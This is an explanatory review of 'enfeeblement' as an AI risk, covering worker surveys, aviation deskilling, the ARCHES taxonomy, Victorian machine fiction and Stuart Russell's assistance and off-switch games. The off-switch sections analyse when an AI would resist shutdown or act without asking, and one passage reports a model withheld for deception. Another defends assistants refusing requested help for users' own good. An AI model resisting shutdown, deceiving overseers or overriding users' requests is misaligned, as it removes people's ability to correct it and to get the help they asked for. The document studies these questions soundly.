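# Enfeeblement in contemporary AI-risk writing and risk taxonomies

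## What enfeeblement means in writing about AI risk

Writers on AI risk use the word "enfeeblement" for a loss that people may suffer by handing too much of their work and too many of their decisions to machines. For example, a software engineer who tracks down a fault by hand reads a lot of unrelated documentation and code, and in doing so learns how the whole system fits together. An engineer who asks an AI model for the cause skips that reading. Anthropic (2025), which makes the Claude models, heard this worry from its own staff when it surveyed 132 engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*. More than half used Claude for debugging every day. Some feared losing the skills they needed to check Claude's code, a problem the company calls the "paradox of supervision". Others were less concerned. One said that the skills could come back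 if anyone needed them, and another said that AI had sped up learning. The survey is evidence of a worry and a plausible mechanism, but nobody tested what these engineers could still do without Claude, and they gave their answers to their own employer under their own names.

The same pattern appeared earlier in aviation. In *Manual Flight Operations*, a 2013 safety alert to airlines, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reported a rise in manual handling errors and warned that continuous use of automatic flight systems could weaken a pilot's ability to recover an aircraft quickly from trouble. The FAA also said these systems had made flying safer. A person's skill can therefore decay even while the person and machine together perform better, and the loss shows only when the machine stops or makes a mistake. In *Is AI ruining our skills?*, Lenharo (2026) reports early evidence of such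 "deskilling" in medicine and computer science.

Enfeeblement is a decline in people's abilities, understanding or will to act for themselves that results from relying on AI. It differs from disempowerment, which is a loss of influence over outcomes, whether or not people's abilities have declined. For example, a translator whom no one hires anymore has lost influence but still has the skill.

### Skill, understanding and will

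The engineers and the pilots risk losing a skill, the ability to do a particular job unaided. Losing an understanding of how society works is a broader problem. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell warned that people could gradually lose the knowledge they need to maintain their own civilisation. A country might keep plenty of competent specialists and still have nobody who understands how its power grid, courts and food supply depend on one another.

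The will to act came into the discussion more slowly, and its fullest treatment is recent. Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, argues that Russell's account misidentifies what is most at risk, which Rousse says is the capacity to care about anything. Rousse treats caring as a set of skills that need exercise. People practise them when something unexpected strikes them as important, when they put a vague unease into words, when they commit themselves without guarantees, and when they make promises to one another and repair broken ones. An AI system that drafts the argument, picks the best option and arranges the meeting removes the occasions for this practice. Rousse's argument is philosophical, includes no measurements, and assumes that caring fades with disuse much as pilots' hand-flying skills do. But it accounts for people who can still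 do something and know why it matters but no longer bother, a case the other two components miss. Practising the task, which would help someone whose skills had faded, would do little for them.

### Alignment and existential catastrophe

Alignment is the degree to which a system does what people want, but this definition doesn't specify which people or what kind of wants. A system may answer to one user, a company or humanity as a whole. It may do what a user asks for at the moment, what the user would want after informed reflection (the user's considered preferences), or what serves society's interests. An assistant that fixes every fault an engineer asks it to fix is well aligned with the engineer's requests, but it is less well aligned with the engineer's considered preferences if the engineer would, on reflection, prefer to stay competent. Much of the disagreement over whether aligned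 AI could enfeeble people depends on which of these meanings of alignment a writer has in mind.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's long-term potential. Convergence Analysis quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's definition from *The Precipice*, "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Extinction is the most obvious way for that to happen, and *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom 2012) adds three others: permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity; flawed realisation, in which it reaches maturity in a "dismally and irremediably flawed" way; and later ruin after a good start. Enfeeblement could fall under stagnation if weakened people let progress lapse, or under flawed realisation if machines brought technology to maturity on behalf of people who could no longer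 direct it. However, Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean all intelligent life that originates on Earth, so whether human enfeeblement counted as an existential catastrophe might depend on what the machines went on to do.

Under any of these headings, the loss must be permanent, which is the hardest condition for enfeeblement to meet. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts a loss of agency as disempowerment only if it is extensive and people have permanently lost any realistic means of revising the arrangements that govern AI. AI taking over a task that people once performed is not enough. Skills look easier to recover than that kind of control, since every generation learns to read from nothing. However, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a loop in which weaker abilities increase dependence and dependence weakens abilities further, even though each person's choice to delegate is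 rational on its own. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) models a similar loop mathematically. Once AI capability passes about 0.85 on the model's scale, human capability collapses abruptly, and from near zero it recovers only if people keep practising for longer than institutions plan ahead. Even prohibitively slow recovery is not permanent loss, though, and in the same model people keep most of their capability if a rule makes them do a fifth of their tasks without AI.

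Some writers avoid the problem of permanence by treating enfeeblement as a risk factor, a condition that makes a catastrophe more likely without being one itself. In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord illustrated the idea with war between great powers, saying that ruling it out would remove perhaps a tenth of the coming century's existential risk. Ord's other example was mass unemployment caused by AI, which might drive distressed nations to extreme policies. Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) generalises the idea in an "accumulative" hypothesis, in which a series of lesser harms weakens society's resilience until some trigger causes a collapse from which it cannot recover.

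A writer who calls enfeeblement a catastrophic end state must show that it would be nearly universal, that it would last, and that a comfortable but incapable humanity would have lost most of what matters. If enfeeblement is instead treated as a risk factor, it may be partial and last only a few decades, as long as a crisis arrives in that time. The writer must then describe the crisis and explain why human weakness would make it worse.

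### Enfeeblement in the ARCHES report

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) write about human extinction. They begin with what they call prepotent AI, technology whose deployment would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, and which no group of people could stop or reverse even if they all agreed to try. Such technology would not have to outthink people in every field, since very fast self-replication or great skill at manipulation might be enough. People need a narrow range of air, water, temperature and food, so most large changes to the planet would kill them. Critch and Krueger expect an unstoppable transformation to do so unless the technology's makers take great care. They call a prepotent system misaligned if humanity could not survive it.

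From extinction they reason backwards. One causal step away are the events in which a misaligned prepotent system goes into use. They label these Tier 1 and sort them by what the developers knew and intended:

- Type 1a: no single team is responsible for the system.
- Type 1b: the team fails to see that its system is prepotent.
- Type 1c: the team fails to see that its system is misaligned.
- Type 1d: the system gets out against the team's wishes, for instance through theft or accident.
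- Type 1e: the team releases it voluntarily.

Tier 2 covers the social conditions, two steps away, that make such events more likely: unsafe races between developers (Type 2a), the economic displacement of humans (2b), human enfeeblement (2c) and the decay of public discussion about existential risk (2d). The tiers reflect causal distance, not seriousness, and Critch and Krueger call enfeeblement a serious risk to the value of human society as it now exists.

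Economic displacement and enfeeblement appear together because both could follow when machines replace human labour, but they lead to extinction in different ways. For displacement, Critch and Krueger imagine autonomous corporations that move from finance and manufacturing into mining, drilling and forestry, until they can supply one another and the economy no longer needs people. Humans would then have nothing to trade for their preservation, even if they remained capable. The machine economy as a whole could become prepotent without anyone having decided to deploy it, which makes it a case of Type 1a. Jan Kulveit and colleagues later built a theory around this kind of lost leverage in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025).

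Critch and Krueger define enfeeblement as people becoming physically or mentally weaker through assistance or interference from AI systems, which is broader than a definition based on reliance alone. In this scenario, machines take over most labour, human faculties weaken, and individuals and institutions make worse decisions. They then mismanage hazardous technologies inherited from earlier, more capable generations. This might raise the chance of Types 1a to 1d and of existential catastrophes unrelated to AI.

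Critch and Krueger give this route a single paragraph, but their definitions support a stronger case for it than they make. Whether a system is unstoppable depends partly on the people who would have to stop it, so as human competence falls, a less capable system can qualify as prepotent. They also observe, under Type 1d, that a system already in use may become unsurvivable because humanity has grown more vulnerable, even if the system hasn't changed. Their example is a conflict that destroys resources or coordination, but a generation unable to run its own infrastructure would seem to be an equally good one. They leave voluntary release (Type 1e) out of the events that enfeeblement might promote, which is odd because in one of their cases of voluntary release, developers fall for morally confusing arguments, and poor judgement ought to make that easier.

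The argument's weak point is its assumption that feeble people would still control the dangerous technologies. If capable and reliable AI systems managed the reactors and laboratories, human incompetence might do little harm, and the worry would shift to whether anyone could notice or correct the systems' mistakes. Critch and Krueger do not settle how far human abilities would have to decline before the decline outweighed what AI adds to safety.

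They propose that societies agree on measures of attention span, numeracy, literacy, working memory and interpersonal skills, and keep up existing measures of physical health, so that they notice a widespread decline as it begins. They concede that most research on how the internet and media affect health has been observational, so it seldom shows what caused a change or which policy would help. The cases above suggest that the measures would also have to capture unaided ability, because people who take a literacy test with an AI system at hand may score better as their own reading gets worse. Measures of general faculties could also miss the loss of the specific competence that concerns the argument. Anthropic's engineers could stop understanding a codebase, or a ministry a dam, while national numeracy scores held steady. The proposed measures also leave out the will to act.

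Critch and Krueger also do not count an enfeebled future as an existential catastrophe in itself. They exclude "suboptimal futures", in which humans exist without flourishing, a category that includes Bostrom's stagnation and flawed realisation. They want to avoid a debate over which futures are suboptimal, and they doubt that most readers would expect "existential" to cover such outcomes. They therefore treat enfeeblement only as a risk factor. Their definition of "misaligned" also focuses on survival, so a prepotent system that kept humanity alive, idle and helpless for ever would not meet it.

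They think the danger could remain even if alignment improved, though. They list enfeeblement among the possible side effects of successful research on making one AI system serve one person well, because consumers might come to depend on such systems for so many mental and physical tasks that their own abilities waste away.

### The main texts from 2019 to 2026

- 2019: Russell, in *Human Compatible*, presents enfeeblement as a danger that remains after engineers have solved the problem of controlling AI, and calls for a cultural remedy.
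- 2020: Critch and Krueger treat it as a social condition that raises the risk of extinction.
- 2022: Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, list it among speculative hazards, with humanity unable to govern itself and wholly dependent on machines.
- 2023: The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, explains it as a result of competition in its overview of catastrophic AI risks.
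- 2023: Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, classify risks by who is accountable and deny that misaligned individual systems are the only source of extinction risk.
- 2024: Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* offers a general model of small harms that add up to collapse.
- 2024: *The AI risk repository* (2024) files the neighbouring ideas of overreliance and lost autonomy under human-computer interaction.
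- 2025: Kulveit and colleagues, in *Gradual Disempowerment*, put lost influence in the place of lost skill.
- 2025: *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives enfeeblement its own heading and stresses the self-reinforcing loop.
- 2026: *The enrichment paradox* models dependence as a state that is very hard to leave.
- 2026: Rousse recasts the loss as one of the capacity to care.
- 2026: *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* reserves the word "existential" for disempowerment that people can never reverse.

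## Stories of machine dependence from 1863 to 1909 and how AI-risk writers use them

People worried about depending on machines long before AI research began. Between 1863 and 1909, four English writers, Samuel Butler, Edward Bulwer-Lytton, H. G. Wells and E. M. Forster, imagined societies in which machines had taken over much of the work. Alan Turing and Stuart Russell later cited two of the four. The stories differ in what people lose and why they lose it, so one story may support an argument that the others do not.

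### Capable people who lose control

Butler was farming sheep in New Zealand when a Christchurch newspaper, *The Press*, printed his letter *Darwin Among the Machines* on 13 June 1863, under the pseudonym Cellarius. Charles Darwin had published *On the Origin of Species* less than four years earlier, and Butler applied its reasoning to machines as though they were a new kingdom of life. Machines do not compete for food or mates, so in place of natural selection he proposed that people keep and improve the machines that serve them best. He described the pocket watch as a descendant of the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century. He predicted that over the ages people would give machines more and more power to regulate themselves, until humans were to machines what horses and dogs are to humans.

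Butler thinks people will go on improving and will probably live better under the machines than they do in their present "wild state", because the machines will need people to build, feed and repair them. But people will lose their supremacy, so the letter describes disempowerment without enfeeblement. They are protected by the leverage they have while the machines need their work. Butler sees that this protection might not last, since machines were already helping to make other machines in 1863.

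Butler's remedy is to destroy every machine at once. If anyone objects that this is impossible, he replies that the objection proves people are already enslaved. But no country could give up farming either, and nobody concludes that wheat governs it. Being unable to give up machines means that people depend on them, but Butler needs a further step to show that machines rule people.

Nine years later Butler, in *Erewhon*, turned the letter into "The Book of the Machines", a treatise that starts a revolution in an imaginary country. The anti-machinists use every available improvement in weaponry to win a civil war that reportedly halves the population, then wreck the more complicated machines and burn the engineers' workshops and all the books on mechanics. Some three centuries later, when the anger has passed, antiquaries collect the surviving fragments and work out what each machine was for,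 though no one wants to run them again. People in *Erewhon* can therefore escape dependence, though only through a devastating war, and can even recover most of the knowledge they destroyed.

In Bulwer-Lytton's *The Coming Race* (1871), the Vril-ya, a people living deep underground, have automata to wait on them at home but are not helpless. They control vril, an energy that heals, drives machinery and kills. Their children tend the machines, so every adult has had practice running them. The Vril-ya live in peace and plenty, but without rivalry or hardship they have stopped producing great literature, and the narrator suspects that the best citizens of London or Boston would either die of boredom among them or start a revolution. The danger in the novel is to the people on the surface, whom the Vril-ya may one day replace. The novel cannot prove that automation is harmless, because its society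 and power source are invented, but it shows that "machines do the work" and "people become incapable" are separate claims.

### Ease and the decline of intelligence

H. G. Wells's *The Time Machine* (1895) gives a biological explanation for enfeeblement. A traveller reaches the year 802,701 and meets the Eloi, small, delicate people who tire easily and lose interest in a stranger within minutes. He reasons that earlier generations had abolished disease, hunger and danger, the hardships that had made intelligence and vigour useful. Without those hardships, he thinks, restless energy became a nuisance to whoever had it, and the weak were at least as well equipped for life as the strong.

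The commentary *H. G. Wells* points out that the novel's adaptations depend on selection among individuals and that Wells avoided explaining how inheritance works. Such changes take many generations, whereas a pilot's hand-flying skills can fade within one career and be recovered with practice. Practice would not restore an ability that people no longer inherit, and Wells gives the Eloi no way to regain what they lost. Present-day arguments about reliance on AI concern years or decades, so his mechanism cannot support them, even if his picture of the result fits.

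The traveller is also half wrong. The Eloi owe their comfort to the Morlocks, who descend from an underground working class, still tend the machinery, and eat the Eloi. He guesses that the Morlocks have kept more initiative because even very good machinery needs some thought from the people who look after it. Ease had removed the need for intelligence more completely from one class than from the other.

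*Erewhon* contains a version of the same idea. A second Erewhonian author defends machines as extra limbs outside the body, but fears that they will ease competition until the human body shrinks to a useless remnant. Butler wrote in his 1901 preface that a few pages of the book came from another newspaper article, which took a different view of machines from the 1863 letter. The novel therefore combines two incompatible accounts, one in which machines are rivals that come to dominate people and another in which they are parts of people, whose bodies waste away.

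### A machine that nobody can repair

*The Machine Stops* (Forster, 1909) sets the loss within human institutions. People live underground in single rooms, and a worldwide Machine supplies their air, food, light, music and conversation. Vashti, the main character, lectures to audiences she never meets. Her son Kuno tells her that people built the Machine to serve them but "we cannot make it do our will now". People's bodies are feeble, partly from disuse and partly because the authorities kill infants who look likely to grow up strong. Some of this weakness is reversible. Kuno exercises until he is fit enough to climb to the surface, where the Machine's repair equipment catches him and drags him back.

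In Forster's *The Machine Stops*, the loss of understanding does more damage than the loss of muscle. In the last part of the story, workers serve the Machine with growing efficiency and shrinking intelligence. The better a man knows his own duties, the less he understands his neighbour's, and nobody understands the whole. The engineers who once did have died, leaving complete instructions, but each successor has mastered only a portion of them. This is close to the loss that Russell warned of in *Human Compatible*, and it can happen without any decline in native intelligence.

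Cultural changes then remove the remaining chances to notice trouble. The authorities abolish the respirators that allowed visits to the surface, and hardly anyone minds. A celebrated lecturer warns against "first-hand ideas" and recommends learning about the French Revolution through a chain of ten intermediaries. People begin to worship the Machine and pray to its instruction manual. Forster writes that the Central Committee only announced these changes, giving way to a pressure whose source no one could identify, and that people called the result progress.

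The breakdown begins with small defects. Vashti hears gasping sighs in her music, fruit arrives mouldy, the bath water stinks, and the poetry machine produces faulty rhymes. She complains to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus, which promises a repair. When she threatens to complain to the Central Committee, she learns that complaints can reach it only through the first committee. People get used to each defect and forget it. Then beds fail to appear all over the world, and the committee admits that the Mending Apparatus needs mending. The lecturer responds by calling for sympathy and patience. Later, someone asks the inhabitants of Sumatra to familiarise themselves with the central power station, which is in France. Light, air and communications fail, and the people underground die.

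This happens only because people have lost both the knowledge to repair the Machine and the habit of insisting on repairs while the faults are small. Users who didn't understand the machinery but kept complaining might have forced the committee to train some engineers during the trouble with the music. Devout users who did understand it might have repaired it as an act of worship.

Forster leaves room for humanity to recover, though Vashti and Kuno die. Kuno has met people living on the surface, whom the underground society calls the Homeless, and he believes that humanity has learnt its lesson. Vashti expects some fool to start the Machine again. If Kuno is right, the story describes the end of one civilisation but not an existential catastrophe, because the survivors preserve humanity's long-term potential.

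### Who cites whom

Similarities between these works are poor evidence that one borrowed from another. In June 1872 Butler complained that people generally put the success of *Erewhon* down to Bulwer-Lytton's novel *The Coming Race*. He said he had finished all but the last twenty pages and a few insertions before the first advertisement for that novel appeared. He read it only after sending back his final proofs, and the many small similarities surprised him. Wells's influence on Forster is better documented, because Forster later called his story a reaction to one of Wells's earlier heavens. The word "heavens" suggests one of Wells's hopeful utopias more than the world of the Eloi.

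Turing (1951), in *Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory*, told a Manchester society that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers, and that people should therefore expect them to take control "in the way that is mentioned in Samuel Butler's 'Erewhon'". He had already listed "The Book of the Machines" in the bibliography of his 1950 paper on whether machines can think. The 1951 reference is accurate if it means the forecast in the treatise, but in the novel's plot the Erewhonians destroy the machines before they can take control. Turing was not predicting enfeeblement, since he expected intellectuals to have plenty to do trying to keep their intelligence up to the machines' standard, which is nearly the opposite of Wells's idle future.

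Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, quotes the same passage from Turing but ends the quotation just before the words about *Erewhon*. He mentions the novel later, when he asks what could stop a malicious person from deploying an unsafe AI system. He notes that *Erewhon* and Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* depict societies that ban all intelligent machines by law and by custom, and he hopes for something less drastic. In Butler's plot, the victors of a civil war wreck complicated machinery in general, but Russell mentions only intelligent machines and leaves out the war. Anyone who uses *Erewhon* as a precedent for a ban would have to count the deaths in that war among the ban's harms.

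Russell credits Forster with imagining a possible future in which humans become a race of "lotus eaters, progressively enfeebled" while machines manage civilisation. In an 80,000 Hours interview, *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*, he calls Forster's story "a pretty good exploration" of how people might lose curiosity and autonomy. He dwells on the absence of useful work and jokes that Forster invented the online lecture course. His description is faithful to the life that Vashti leads in the story, but Russell treats that life as a disaster alongside nuclear war and climate change, even if the Machine never stops.

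An AI system that could reliably diagnose and repair itself would prevent the collapse in Forster's last pages, but it would not address Russell's complaint about purposeless lives. Conversely, someone who thinks that comfortable, incurious people have lost nothing important could still worry about who will repair the Machine. Writers who cite the story should therefore say whether they mean the collapse or the loss of purpose. The same applies to the film *WALL-E*, which the Center for AI Safety uses as its illustration.

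### What fiction can contribute to an argument

By following his scenario from beginning to end, Forster shows how a society could keep complete instructions for its technology and still be unable to repair it. The division of labour explains what might otherwise sound contradictory. He also describes a failure that a definition of enfeeblement would not suggest, and that is more specific than anything Critch and Krueger describe. The repair system fails along with whatever it is meant to repair, and people can complain only through the department at fault.

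None of this shows how likely such outcomes are. Forster's ending requires people to forget how to make repairs, the automatic repairs to fail, the failure to spread across the world, and nobody outside the system to step in. If, for illustration, each of these had an even chance once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all four would be one in sixteen. Every further detail lowers that chance, although readers usually find a more detailed story more convincing.

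A sceptic can go further, because authors choose their endings. Forster decided that the Mending Apparatus would break, and he could just as easily have included a few curious engineers in Sumatra. Novelists also have little use for a machine that never fails. Four stories of collapse therefore tell us about storytelling and the fears of their period, but they are not four observations of what machines do to people.

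Wells and Butler both included cautions in their own books. Wells's traveller later calls his first theory of the Eloi "plausible enough—as most wrong theories are!" Butler gives a sharper warning in the 1872 preface to *Erewhon*, where he presents the chapters on machines as an example of "the specious misuse of analogy", aimed at a book he declines to name. Turing therefore took his image of machine control from reasoning that Butler had made faulty on purpose. The conclusion might still be true, but citing Butler is not evidence for it.

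Readers can draw different lessons from the same story. In *Man is the Measure*, Jonsson agrees with Forster that the society in "The Machine Stops" ignored human nature and became subservient to its tools, but argues that he did not draw out everything his vision implies. She thinks the story also teaches that people must adapt to the larger environment and stay aware of it. A government following Forster's lesson would change how people use their tools, while one following Jonsson's would keep the respirators and send people to the surface.

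The best defence of citing these works is that they supply hypotheses, which can come from anywhere as long as people can test them. The differences between the stories are then useful because their mechanisms lead to different predictions. In Butler's account, people would stay skilled while the machines they maintain gained control, so tests of human ability would miss the change. Wells describes a process too slow for any study of living users to confirm or refute. Forster's predictions are the easiest to check. In a heavily automated hospital or power company, an investigator could look for specialists who know their own part while nobody can explain how the parts connect, and for staff who no longer report faults they have grown used to. The investigator could also switch off the automated diagnosis in a safe exercise and ask staff to trace a fault. A bad result would be evidence about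 that organisation, but it would fall far short of showing that a whole civilisation could fail in the same way.

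## Stuart Russell: enfeeblement after the control problem is solved

Russell thinks a future like Forster's could arrive even if the machines never broke down or acted against anyone's interests. Most warnings about AI concern systems that escape human control or pursue the wrong goal. Russell has a proposal for preventing that, but he presents enfeeblement as a danger that would remain even if the proposal worked.

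### Three principles for machines

Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, describes the control problem as "retaining absolute power over machines that are more powerful than us". He attributes the problem to what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people write down an objective and the machine pursues it. King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and his food and his daughter turned to gold too. A very capable machine with a slightly wrong objective could do similar damage. It would also have a reason to resist being switched off, since it could not achieve its objective while off.

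Russell would replace the fixed objective with three principles:

- The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
- The machine is uncertain at first what those preferences are.
- Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

Russell uses "preferences" to cover everything a person might care about, however far in the future. He asks readers to imagine watching two films, each showing in full detail a life they might lead, and then saying which life they would choose. A wish to stay competent is therefore a preference like any other. Russell wants machines to learn what each person prefers, not to adopt one ideal set of values, and as a first approximation he gives everyone's preferences equal weight.

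### How an assistance game works

The mathematical version of these principles is the assistance game, a model in which a machine tries to satisfy a person's preferences while uncertain what they are. *AssistanceZero* (2025) traces the idea to papers from 2014 and 2016 that used other names for it. A person and a machine act in the same environment. In state s, the person takes action a_H, the machine takes action a_R, and both receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ). Here θ (theta) stands for the person's preferences, which determine how good each outcome is. Only the person knows θ. Because they share the reward, the machine cannot gain at the person's expense.

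The machine begins with a probability for each θ it considers possible. When the person acts, the machine raises the probability of the preferences that would have made this action likely and lowers the others. In symbols, P(θ | behaviour) is proportional to P(behaviour | θ) × P(θ). The machine then chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward under its current beliefs about θ. Russell counts requests, commands, permissions and even inaction as behaviour. The person can also teach the machine by choosing a less convenient action that reveals more about what she wants.

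### Why the machine lets people switch it off

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) reduces the control problem to a single decision. A machine is considering an action whose value to a person, U, may be positive or negative. It can act at once, bypassing the person; switch itself off, which is worth zero; or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or press the off switch.

If the person can tell whether U is positive and chooses accordingly, waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)], the average value of the action with every harmful case counted as zero. That is never less than the value of acting at once, E[U], or of switching off. Suppose the machine assigns a 60 per cent chance to the action being worth 10 to the person and a 40 per cent chance to its being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average, while waiting is worth 6 because the person blocks the harmful cases. The machine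 therefore leaves the switch alone to serve its own objective. If it were certain that the action was good, it would gain nothing by waiting, which is why Russell insists on uncertainty.

The calculation assumes that the person can tell good proposals from bad ones. If she judges wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e in this example, and once e rises above 0.4, the machine serves her better by acting without asking. Knowing her own preferences is not enough to keep e low. She may know exactly what she wants from a power grid and still be unable to tell whether a proposed change would provide it. Widespread enfeeblement could therefore weaken the machine's reason to defer, on which Russell's solution to the control problem partly depends.

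*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion using a later version of the game, in which the person and the AI each see only part of the situation. An AI that knows everything the person knows has no incentive to defer, while an AI can always defer without loss if the person knows everything it knows. Between these extremes, however, giving the person more information sometimes makes the AI defer less, so educating people better would not automatically make machines more deferential.

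### What the model leaves open

In the basic assistance game, the person's preferences (θ) are constant. The machine tries to learn them, but the theory does not predict what the person will want after thirty years of help. Russell lists changing preferences among the unsolved problems, and asks whether a machine should serve the preferences a person has in 2022, those the person will have in 2035, or some average of the two.

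The other formal results he cites also don't show that a machine would protect what people can do unaided. A machine that solves an assistance game does not make people worse off, given certain assumptions about its initial beliefs. A machine that knows nothing about human preferences will still tend to disturb the world as little as possible and to take "empowering" actions, which increase the range of things a person can do. But these results cover only what the person can do while the machine is there. An earpiece that translates every language gives a traveller more options but also removes the main reason to learn any of them. A machine would protect unaided ability only if its beliefs about θ included the possibility that people value that ability.

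Researchers have also solved these games only in simple settings. According to *AssistanceZero*, most work before 2025 used about ten or fewer reward parameters and small grid worlds in which the goal might be to collect lemons or gemstones. *AssistanceZero* extended the method to an environment with about 10^400 possible goals. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for both the human and the assistant to learn near-optimal behaviour in repeated interactions. Progress on computation has been fast, but handling a very large set of possible goals is a different problem from helping a person whose goals change because of the help.

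Russell does not think anyone has solved the control problem. In June, the German news report *KI-Experte Russell warnt vor Auslöschung der Menschheit* (2026) carried his warning that humanity was losing control of AI. In the autumn, OpenAI scrapped a model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, because tests showed it was deceptive and misaligned in other ways. "I think it's about time," Russell said of the decision in The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*.

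According to InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), he also said there that building machines that know exactly what people want is an unattainable goal. He regretted using the term "alignment" in 2014 and rejected the idea that engineers could align a system once and then leave it to run. These remarks are about control, not enfeeblement, but they affect how to read his earlier argument. If machines can never know people's preferences perfectly, solving the control problem would mean building machines that keep consulting people, which would work only while people could give useful answers.

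### The argument at the end of *Human Compatible*

Russell turns to enfeeblement in the closing pages of the book's last chapter, "Problem Solved?", after summarising Forster's story. He begins by estimating that the more than 100 billion people who have lived on Earth have spent about a trillion person-years learning and teaching, or roughly ten years each. This was necessary because civilisation could continue only if each new generation rebuilt it in their own minds. Paper helped carry knowledge between generations, but a book has no effect until someone learns what it contains.

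Russell worries about machines that can apply knowledge as well as store it. If they can run civilisation by themselves, it can carry on without anyone understanding how, and the practical incentive to pass knowledge on disappears. He thinks this would be very hard to reverse and that a trillion years of cumulative learning would "in a real sense, be lost". People would become passengers on a ship operated by machines, "on a cruise that goes on forever", as in the film *WALL-E*.

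Russell does not explain why reversal would be so hard. When a human tradition dies out, no one is left to teach it, but in his scenario the machines still hold all the knowledge and would presumably make excellent tutors. The difficulty must therefore lie in motivation. People who have never needed to know anything difficult might not want to start learning, and might have no one around them who admired the effort. This is a plausible claim about psychology and culture, but the estimate of a trillion years does not support it, because it measures how much effort people have made out of necessity, not how much they would have made anyway.

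Russell then considers the reply that "a good consequentialist", someone who judges actions by their results, would give: enfeeblement is plainly a bad result, so well-designed machines would not cause it. He agrees that machines might understand how much autonomy and competence matter to people, and might insist that people keep responsibility for their own well-being. But he worries that "myopic, lazy humans may disagree". He also sees a tragedy of the commons, in which choices that make sense for each individual ruin something that everyone shares. Years of hard study may look pointless to any one person when machines already have the skills, but if everyone reasons this way, humanity loses its autonomy.

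Myopia and the tragedy of the commons are different problems. A myopic person gives up a skill that she will later wish she had kept, and better foresight would help her. Foresight is not enough in a commons. One citizen who understands the water supply protects thousands who do not, but because they get most of the benefit, even a far-sighted citizen may leave the studying to someone else. An assistant that looked after its owner's long-term interests could correct the myopia, but it would have little reason to make its owner study waterworks for the neighbours' sake unless it also gave weight to their preferences.

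In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020), Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, including Russell, study a machine that acts for several people whose preferences may differ widely. They note that impossibility theorems from voting theory apply, so people may have reasons to mislead the machine about what they want. In one version of the game, people must show their preferences through choices that affect their own payoffs, and lying is less attractive because a bad choice can lower those payoffs. The same problem could arise with enfeeblement if everyone wanted society to keep a supply of competent engineers but each person exaggerated how much he or she would hate the training.

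Russell concludes that the remedy seems to be cultural rather than technical, and compares it to a modern version of Sparta's military ethos. He says it would require "human preference engineering on a global scale". Earlier in the book he objects to social media algorithms that make users more predictable by changing their preferences, so he needs a way to distinguish acceptable changes from unacceptable ones. He could appeal to the direction of the change, since he wants people to move towards autonomy and ability, or to consent, since a public movement can argue its case openly, but he does not develop either criterion.

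### Would the machines refuse to help too much?

Russell has given seemingly conflicting answers about whether well-designed machines would prevent enfeeblement. In 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, a 2020 interview with Robert Wiblin, he says that his first principle already takes care of the problem. He argues that people do not, in the long run, want to depend too much on machines, so a properly designed machine would sometimes refuse to tie a person's shoelaces, as parents do when a child is old enough to learn. In *If We Succeed*, two years later, he grants that machines may hold back so that people have to exert themselves. "But exertion is tiring," he writes, and people may design systems that are a little more helpful than the machines would otherwise be, a slope he calls "very slippery indeed".

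Russell's book already contains both claims, so he has not changed his mind. In it he predicts that machines will say no and that lazy humans may overrule them, and on the last page he describes a parent who could tie a child's shoelaces but chooses not to. The claims are compatible as long as they concern different machines. In the interview, Russell describes what a machine would do if it served people's considered preferences. In the 2022 article, he describes which machines people would actually build.

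This reconciliation may conflict with commercial incentives. In *Human Compatible*, Russell is optimistic partly because companies can make money from systems that learn what their users want and defer to them. But an assistant that made its users practise could lose customers. Wiblin's introduction to the interview describes a similar difficulty from the book: an assistant that cared equally about everyone would help needier people in Somalia instead of its owner, so hardly anyone would buy it. Customers who find one assistant too strict can also switch to an easier one simply because they are in a hurry, without deciding to become incapable.

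Even a manufacturer that followed all three principles would have to decide how the machine should interpret requests for help. Suppose a machine thinks it equally likely that its user cares only about getting letters written and that she also wants to remain able to write them. It assumes that the first kind of user asks for help 90 per cent of the time and the second kind 30 per cent. If she asks on three occasions out of three, the probability that she wants to keep the skill falls from 1 in 2 to 1 in 28. If the machine instead assumes that people are short-sighted, and that both kinds of user ask 90 per cent of the time, the same three requests leave the probability at 1 in 2. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that whether the machine should refuse depends on its designers' assumptions about human weakness as well as on the user's behaviour.

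Russell recognises that people's behaviour does not always reflect what they want. A machine that watched someone lose at chess and assumed perfect rationality would conclude that the loser had wanted to lose, so the machine has to model the ways in which people fall short of their aims. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he adds that people are making the Earth less habitable although they do not prefer that outcome, and that AI could help them notice the discrepancy. Chess and climate are easier cases than enfeeblement because nearly everyone agrees that checkmate is bad for the loser and that an uninhabitable planet is bad for its inhabitants. People disagree about whether a person has lost anything important when she can no longer write a letter unaided.

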